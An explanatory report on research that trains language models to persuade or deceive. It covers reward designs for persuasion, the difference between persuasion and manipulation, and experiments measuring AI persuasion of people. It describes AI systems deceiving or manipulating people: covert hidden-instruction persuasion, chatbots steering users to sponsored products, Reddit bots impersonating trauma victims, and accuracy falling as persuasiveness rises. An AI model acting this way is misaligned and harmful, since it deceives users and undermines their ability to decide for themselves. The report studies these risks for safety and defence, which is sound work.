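# Dual-use risks of research that trains AI to persuade and deceive

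## What is this research, and why is it called dual-use?

Some AI safety researchers train language models to persuade or deceive so that they can measure how dangerous such models could become and develop defences against them. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The research is called dual-use because a model, dataset or training recipe made for defence could also help someone run a fraud or a propaganda campaign.

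*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is a small, clear example. It uses a set of 1,221 games, each based on a criminal trial at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror. They exchange messages for three rounds, and after each round the juror reports its probability of convicting, from 0 to 1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward is μ_T − μ_0, where μ_0 is the juror's starting probability and μ_T is its probability after the last round. If the juror starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.6, the prosecutor earns 0.5. Training then makes messages like those that earned high rewards more likely in later games.

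In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) add a reward after every turn. Their model tries to persuade a simulated person who has hidden reasons for resisting, in scenarios about health care, financial advice, management, education and personal relationships. After each of the model's replies, the researchers ask the simulated person three yes-or-no questions that the model doesn't see. One asks whether the person is now more open to the proposal than before. The reward is the change since the previous turn in how strongly the answers lean towards yes.

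In both projects, the persuader is the trained model, the target is the person or model it tries to influence, and the belief shift is the difference between the target's stated belief before and after the exchange. The method doesn't depend on the subject being an old murder trial. A defender could have the trained prosecutor argue with a model that should stay truthful under pressure, record where that model gives in, and retrain it on those exchanges. A propagandist could use the same persuader, replace the indictment with a rumour about an election, and send the messages to voters. A skill learned against a simulated juror may not work on real people, and if it doesn't, the propagandist gains much less than the defender.

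### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

AI researchers now commonly define persuasion broadly, as any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fitness coach who presents the scientific evidence that exercise improves health. This is rational persuasion because the client can check the reasons and reject them.

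Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the target's reasoning. For example, a coach manipulates a client by shaming them about their body. El-Sayed and colleagues count a model's output as manipulative when it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, behaviour or preferences; it does this by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to damage the person's ability to decide for themselves.

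Deception means deliberately causing a false belief, as when a coach invents an alarming blood test to mislead a client. El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Manipulation doesn't always involve deception, though. A coach can also manipulate a client through shame without causing any false belief, and a filter that catches only false statements would miss this.

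These distinctions are easier to define than to apply to a transcript. The coach may cite the evidence and shame the client in one sentence, and Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that a selective choice of true facts falls somewhere between argument and manipulation. Definitions also differ on borderline cases, so two studies that count bad tactics may be counting different things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define manipulation as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding, so open body shaming might not qualify. El-Sayed and colleagues place coercion outside persuasion, whereas Wei and colleagues include threats and social punishment in their list of 11 "misaligned" persuasion strategies.

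The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply to a program, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions or beliefs. Jones and Bergen avoid this question by defining strategic deception in terms of behaviour. A system deceives strategically if it can produce true output but selectively produces misleading output when its rewards or instructions favour that. A model that gets a date wrong because of a gap in its training does not meet this test, even though it also misinforms the reader. Similar caution is needed about the beliefs of those being persuaded. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), a project on making models harder to mislead, covers only the beliefs that models express in their outputs. People also report beliefs that they think others will approve of, so a measured belief shift is always a shift in what the target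 states.

### How a reward produces a persuader

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example of how a language model behaves when it has only learned to predict text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplies the name and then continues with loosely related fragments of web page text. A finished chatbot answers in a sentence or two and stops. The difference comes from post-training, the training that developers apply after a model has learned to predict text.

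One method of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. In mathematics, a program can often score the answers by checking them. No such check exists for qualities such as helpfulness, so developers collect many human judgements about which of two answers is better and train another model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes in a piece of text and outputs a single number for how good the text is.

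Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", a stand-in for what the developer wants. In persuasion training, the reward μ_T − μ_0 contains no term for truth, so a sound inference from the evidence and an invented witness earn the same reward if they move the juror equally far. The algorithm will favour whichever is easier to find. Jones and Bergen raise the more speculative worry that RL, which has produced programs that play Go better than the people who built them, might similarly produce arguments that persuade people in ways their developers do not understand.

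Models can persuade without being trained specifically to do so. They learn persuasive language from the adverts, speeches and sermons in their original training text, and simply telling them to convince somebody of something can prompt them to use it.

### Measuring, training and defending

A researcher who instructs an existing model to persuade or deceive is measuring what it already does, without changing its parameters. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used a Google model that they had not trained to manipulate. They told it to push volunteers towards one side of a question about policy, money or health, and in some conversations they explicitly told it to use manipulative tactics.

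Such tests can measure efficacy, how far the model's attempts change beliefs or behaviour, or propensity, how often it attempts persuasion or uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Akbulut and colleagues connect each with a kind of harm. Manipulation wrongs the target as a process even when it fails, because it tries to get around their judgement, and propensity is the measure for that. Harm from the outcome requires that the target changes course and is worse off for it, and efficacy serves as a rough proxy. (Honest persuasion can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues mention someone whom good arguments convince to give a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.)

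Companies use tests like these to judge whether a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. Google DeepMind uses the term critical capability level (CCL) for a threshold at which a model could pose severe risk without these safeguards. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes an exploratory CCL for manipulation. In red teaming, which has a related aim, testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

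Training a model to do more is a different activity because it creates something new. Liu and colleagues set out to build a more persuasive model. Other researchers deliberately give a model a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, to study how the trait arises and whether a given remedy removes it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology.

Researchers also use such results to build defences. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* generates branching dialogues with language models and uses them to train a model to resist misleading arguments while still accepting valid corrections. Accepting corrections matters because a model that never changes its answer is not useful either. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026) describes training models to recognise persuasive tactics and keep to the correct answer. Defences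 can also target the persuader. Wei and colleagues try reducing the prosecutor's reward whenever a judging model finds a forbidden tactic in the prosecutor's messages.

People confuse these activities partly because a single project may include all of them. Wei and colleagues measure their models before training, train them to persuade, and then test remedies. The boundaries between the activities are also unclear. Elicitation, which tries to bring out the most a model can do, may start with a better prompt and end with extra training, because prompting alone can underestimate what a determined user would get. An evaluator who adds that training has made the model more persuasive in order to measure it. It still helps to ask whether a project produced a more persuasive model, and whether the defence required one.

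### Where the term comes from

In arms control, "dual use" described civilian technology that could also serve military purposes. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) applied the term to biology, where the techniques that lead to vaccines can also lead to weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, credit that report with the phrase "dual use dilemma". Earlier policy had tried to stop the spread of materials and equipment, for instance through export controls, but *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014) recounts how the research itself became the concern. According to *Dual-use decision making* (2015), two events in 2001 contributed to this shift. Australian scientists engineered a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice, which raised the fear that someone could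 alter a related human virus in the same way, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. An American advisory board later defined a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern". The definition quoted in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* (2017) covers life-science work whose products others could foreseeably and "directly" misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Imperiale and Casadevall thought the label had failed in its main purpose, to show clearly which research needs extra scrutiny. In July 2026 the US government replaced its 2024 policy on such research, as explained in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness agency, ASPR. The new policy (United States Government, 2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function"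 research, which makes biological agents more dangerous, but does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern.

### What a project leaves behind

Biologists usually apply the dual-use dilemma to a single piece of research that has both a good and a bad use. A machine-learning project can be divided into several pieces, and each gives a bad actor a different amount of uplift, meaning how much more that person can do with the piece than without it.

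- The idea, here that a change in stated belief can serve as a reward, fits in a sentence, and nobody can take it back. Its uplift is probably small. Jones and Bergen were already discussing direct rewards for persuasion in 2024.
- The method is the worked-out version: how to simulate a target, read its belief and turn the reading into a reward that training can use. It spares a copyist the failed attempts.
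- Data varies a great deal. Games based on centuries-old court records give little away. Conversations with real people, each matched with how far that person's view moved, would show a manipulator what works on humans.
- Code turns the description into something that runs. Someone who could not have rebuilt the method from a paper may still manage to put in new scenarios.
- A reward model that predicts how persuasive a message will be is useful even without a trained persuader, because its owner can have an ordinary chatbot write many drafts and keep the one with the highest score. In the Old Bailey project the simulated juror does this job.
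- The weights, which make up most of a model's parameters, hold the finished ability. If the developers release an open-weight model, anyone can download it and retrain it, and the developers cannot recall the copies.

Wei and colleagues published their dataset details, prompt formats, training configurations and source code, as researchers in the field commonly do so that others can repeat a result. They trained their prosecutors from small open-weight models in the Qwen series, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. If the trained weights are withheld but the starting model and code are public, someone can still copy the work by paying for another training run, which is a modest obstacle for a model of that size.

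## How persuasive is AI toward people?

The danger of a copied persuasive model depends on how much it influences real people. The effect is large when a model argues a case in a text conversation of about ten minutes. In one comparison with human experts, models moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters did. The effect is far smaller when a model has to fit its argument into everyday use, and most of it fades within months.

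### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations, with 6,923 people as targets of persuasion. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper was first posted in June 2026 and revised in November.

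In the first three experiments, each target rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A web platform randomly matched each target with a human persuader, a model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, or a control chat in which ChatGPT-4o discussed a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell targets whether their partner was human. They measured persuasion as how much more targets' beliefs shifted than in the control chat. The models averaged about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders.

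| Human persuaders | Number of people | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone, while the other leads pool all three, so the last two columns don't add up to the same total in every row.)

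The experts had good reason to try hard, since every group except the random workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which positions to argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. Roughly the best tenth of the 1,154 online workers who started the tournament went on to face the AI. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. Even the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, four below the AI average in those experiments.

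AI has only recently become more persuasive than people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and found models about as persuasive as people on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message.

### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about 95 seconds. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues restricted some of the models to shorter, slower replies, aiming for 51 words and a wait of 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from −1.7 to +1.6. Because the researchers limited length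 and speed together, we can't tell from this result which matters more. The restricted AI also still had longer conversations than the coached debaters, averaging 6.4 turns compared with 4.7.

The extra words mostly carried information. The researchers had told the models to persuade by providing information, the approach that worked best in an earlier and larger experiment. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Targets also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, while their enjoyment fell by only about half as much.

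This is good circumstantial evidence, but the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own. It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each claim might add a little persuasive effect, a longer list is more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person, and people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The claims don't have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. Targets were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had a correlation of only 0.05 with the target's sense that the persuader had lied, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This suggests that audiences can't be relied on to filter out a dishonest persuader.

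Coaching increased the debaters' persuasive effect much less than slowing the AI reduced its effect. Over two four-hour sessions, the 43 debaters who came back could argue with the model that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the target, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance. They had apparently learned what the AI was doing but could not type fast enough to do it. They might have done better in ordinary campaign work, because the platform blocked copying and pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. Someone with prepared paragraphs to paste could probably close part of the gap.

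### Voters and conspiracy theories

People are harder to persuade about national elections than about British policy positions, which are a fairly easy target because many people have no settled view on them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had models argue for a leading candidate before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points out of 100 in the United States. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models directly with standard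 campaign advertisements in tests on 19,145 people. The models outperformed the advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

Lin and colleagues also tested a model that had to avoid facts and evidence. In Canada, the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 percentage points after an ordinary persuasive conversation and by 2.5 after one without facts. This supports the idea that much of the persuasive effect comes from information. However, the same restriction made no detectable difference to how many people said they would vote for Poilievre's rival Mark Carney, so facts may not matter equally in every contest.

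Conspiracy theories illustrate the dual-use problem because the same model can argue for or against them. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against the theory. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference in size that could easily be due to chance. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. However, very large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory, with 16% of people moving by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favor.

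Safeguards in the standard GPT-4o made surprisingly little difference. The model agreed to promote conspiracy theories almost every time and raised belief in them by 11.9 points. When the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments, the increase fell to 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered belief by 11.0 points. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. An instruction to be accurate helps against careless deployment, but a propagandist who writes the instructions can leave it out.

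People in these experiments did not stay misled. After the first experiment, they were told in a second conversation that the AI had misled them and why its false claims were wrong, and their belief dropped to 5.8 points below where it had started. Outside an experiment, people would have to find out that the model had lied before they could get this kind of correction.

Many people worry most about personalisation, where a model uses what it knows about someone to choose its arguments. The evidence that this makes messages more persuasive is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues cite one study in which messages matched to a reader's psychological profile persuaded significantly better, and another that found only small gains. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals, or letting them talk with the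 AI, was much more persuasive than one generic message. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people who had no prior knowledge of the topic, an AI assistant was more likely than an expert to persuade participants even when its advice was not personalised. Personalisation might still matter over a longer relationship. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which personalisation made users more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool, and a single paid conversation is too short for that kind of trust to develop.

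### From a shift on a scale to a vote or a sale

How many votes a conversation changes depends on how many people start close to the point where they would switch, so an average shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale does not mean that 10% of people change their vote. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 0 to 100, those above 50 vote yes, and a conversation raises every rating by 10. Only people who started between 40 and 50 change their vote. The yes side gains 20 votes if 20 people were in that range, but only two if opinion was polarised and just two people were there.

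In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied American voters' opinions of a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. One openly persuasive conversation moved answers by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100. The researchers then treated one of their questions, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a ballot vote. Many people were close to switching between yes and no, and the conversation changed the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. This figure is large partly because the researchers counted a neutral answer as a no, so a supporter who moved one step, from mild support to neutral, counted as a lost vote.

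Far fewer voters were undecided in the American presidential race, and the shift of nearly four points that PsyPost reports came with smaller changes in stated votes. Lin and colleagues report that people who had talked with a pro-Harris model were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Kamala Harris than people who had talked with a pro-Trump model. The corresponding figure for Donald Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the equivalent differences were 8 to 10 points.

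*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did, not just how they said in a survey they would vote. AI models talked with British adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 people, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points respectively, compared with a chat about something non-political.

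The same experiments suggest that changing people's minds and getting them to act are different skills. In the first, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found a correlation of only 0.05 between how much each combination raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing. In the second, they compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. One reason may be that opinions mostly changed among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures mostly came from people who did. These samples are too small to rule out a moderate link, but the results are a reason not to predict behaviour from changes in belief.

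Persuading people to give money is a harder test than persuading them to sign something. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the same charity. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since it raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The objection is fair, particularly because participants had only just received the bonus. It applies less to the comparison between the AI and the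 canvassers than to the absolute amounts, since both asked people to give from a £1 bonus.

Chatbots can steer people toward sponsored products, but this may not make people more willing to pay for them. In two experiments for *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick a free book, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one. Participants could then swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

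A sponsor could still profit from that. If people kept sponsored books at the typical rate of about 35%, the share of all shoppers who ended up with one would rise from roughly 8% to 21%. Labels gave little protection. With a warning and a visible "Sponsored" tag, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, that share fell to 40.7%, but only 14.6% of people noticed any bias.

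### How long the effect lasts

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions within minutes of the conversation, which was long one of the best reasons to doubt them. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people targeted for persuasion in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same positions again. For these conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had been asked for donations received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

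Two points after most of a year is a small effect, but politeness towards the researchers does not easily explain it. With only one late measurement, we can't tell when the rest of the effect disappeared. Evidence from shorter follow-ups suggests that much of the effect can last for weeks. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot gave people a more favourable view of social media, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, though conversations meant to make them more confident failed. Linch mentions a 2024 study in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later.

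How long a persuasive effect needs to last depends on its use. A campaign that reaches undecided voters in the last week before an election needs its effect to last only days. A government that wanted to change what a population believes would have to persuade the same people repeatedly, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Persuasion in everyday use

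Nearly all of these large effects come from studies that paid people to hold a conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure. In a real campaign, voters must first encounter the message and then be moved by it, two steps that Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call "receive" and "accept". A paid survey more or less guarantees the first step.

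Velez and colleagues removed that guarantee. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their existing view on basic income, briefly, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and one of them, with 632 people, was assigned a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

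Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On the hypothetical ballot, covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), and open persuasion shifted it by 21 points.

Lack of exposure explains only part of this difference. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of people never encountered it, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics halfway through to give it more chances to come up. The hidden instructions increased the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the argument had moved each of these additional people as much as an open conversation did,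 the average effect would have been about 0.18 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.51). The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The covert messages were also weak, which isn't surprising given that the passages naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably exaggerates the difference between the open and covert effects. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while a covert mention might have happened weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before that survey, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, although these people may differ from the rest. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it after seeing how small the covert effect was, so nobody knows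 how much of the 21-point shift would have lasted.

Users in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company could make its chatbot argue harder or more often, but users would then be more likely to notice, and so would outsiders who compare the chatbot's answers over time. Chatbots also have few chances to persuade people about politics. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

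Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence of effective AI persuasion in the real world. Linch finds the real-world impact so modest that, despite the experiments, they rate current AI as more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional persuader. The lack of evidence only weakly supports these views, because a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect and its effect on votes even harder to measure.

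In one well-known counterexample, recounted by Linch, researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds, whereas contractors in OpenAI's own tests had put the same model's arguments at about the 78th. The accounts pretended to be, among others, a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, lies that few ethics committees would let a researcher use. The people they argued with were unpaid and didn't know about the experiment, but they had come to the forum to hear opposing arguments, so they were unusually attentive.

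The experiments with human experts took place in writing, and a good canvasser may do better on a doorstep, where tone of voice and rapport can help. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this, though they cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. The human persuaders were also strangers to their targets, and an AI might not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor. These limits matter less for judging misuse, because political campaigns already send billions of text messages in each American election cycle, and fraudsters who work through messages are usually strangers to their targets too.

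Covert persuasion could also have a larger effect than the one-point result. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained and changed only its instructions. They acknowledge that a company willing to train a chatbot to persuade might achieve more.

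## How much does training for persuasion add?

In the largest experiments on people, methods designed to make models more persuasive raised a small model's persuasive effect by about three points out of 100 and that of the strongest models by roughly one point or less. Training a model to persuade another language model that plays the person produces much larger gains. In one project, this training gave a small model about twice the success rate of the best untrained competitor. How much of that gain would carry over to people is unclear, and there are reasons to expect that a good part would not.

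### The experiments on people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Adults talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The experiments involved 42,357 people, who are counted as 76,977 participants because some took part more than once. The researchers measured effects in points out of 100 relative to a control group, as in the later contest with expert persuaders.

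GPT-4o shifted people's views 2.9 points (41%) more by talking with them than by showing them a 200-word message. About 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The researchers then compared several ways of making the conversation more persuasive. Changing the models' instructions required the fewest resources. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple instruction. Appealing to the person's moral values moved people 0.8 points less, and "deep canvassing", which starts by drawing out the person's own views, moved them 1.5 points less.

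Personalisation added little. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods: giving the persuader each person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, training models on personalised conversations, and using personal details such as age, party and ideology to choose between replies. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version gained more than one point. Smaller studies had disagreed about whether personalisation works. This one was large enough to show that it does, at least in a single conversation about politics, but the instructions mattered about five times as much.

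Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. However, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the two were probably the same size. That is more than the researchers' trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The difference presumably came from OpenAI's post-training, which outsiders can't inspect. A company can therefore make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive by changing its general training, perhaps without intending to.

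### What training for persuasion bought

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested two methods designed specifically to increase persuasion. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples. They chose about 9,000 conversations in which people had changed their minds more than their starting views and backgrounds would predict, and trained two open-weight Llama models on them. This increased persuasion by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. One possible reason is that some of these people were just easier to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful by imitating their conversations.

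The second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. At every turn, the persuader wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. The persuader's parameters never change in this method, so it is not reinforcement learning.

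| Persuader | Effect without the reward model, in points | Effect with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.9 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.6 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 0.3 |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 1.0 |

(The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third. In the second experiment, the reward model made no detectable difference to the OpenAI models.)

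The study's headline figure, that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%, matches the first row. It is a relative gain, since the extra 3.0 points are 51% of the original 5.9. It does not mean that the method persuaded an extra 51% of people or moved ratings by 51 points. If people in the control group rated a policy at 50 on average, similar people would rate it at about 56 after talking with the ordinary small model, and at about 59 with the reward model choosing the replies.

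It is also the most favourable case. The average gain was 2.3 points, or 32%, for the two Llama models, and 0.6 points, or about 6%, for the commercial models across both experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variation to choose from. They also think their method could have done better, because all the candidate replies in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, so the reward model could not choose between strategies.

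The instruction to use facts and evidence also added 2.3 points, so a paragraph that anyone could write increased persuasion about as much as a reward model built from tens of thousands of conversations with people. The two can be combined, but someone who wanted a more persuasive chatbot would be sensible to start with the instructions.

### How a small model matched a large one

With the reward model, the smaller Llama was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. The result worried Hackenburg and colleagues because a model with 8 billion parameters can run on a good laptop, and whoever runs it can avoid the safeguards that companies build into their own chatbots. They concluded that people with limited computing power might be able to build highly persuasive systems.

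The small model relied on GPT-4o, a large commercial model, to choose every reply, so the comparison is less alarming than it first appears. The researchers had trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI could have refused to host it. The system also depended on the 56,283 conversations, which would be expensive to collect again. A propagandist could try to train a small open-weight reward model in place of GPT-4o, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

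Selection helps a weak model so much because a model that writes unevenly will sometimes produce a very good reply, and the reward model picks that one to show the person. A model whose replies are all good gains less from selection. This also suggests a limit to the method, since it can only choose among replies that the persuader is able to write.

### Why accuracy fell

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations and a version with web search to rate each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. On a sample of messages, the ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the study's threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

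| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, with the Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations, with the Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

Instructions had a similar effect. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

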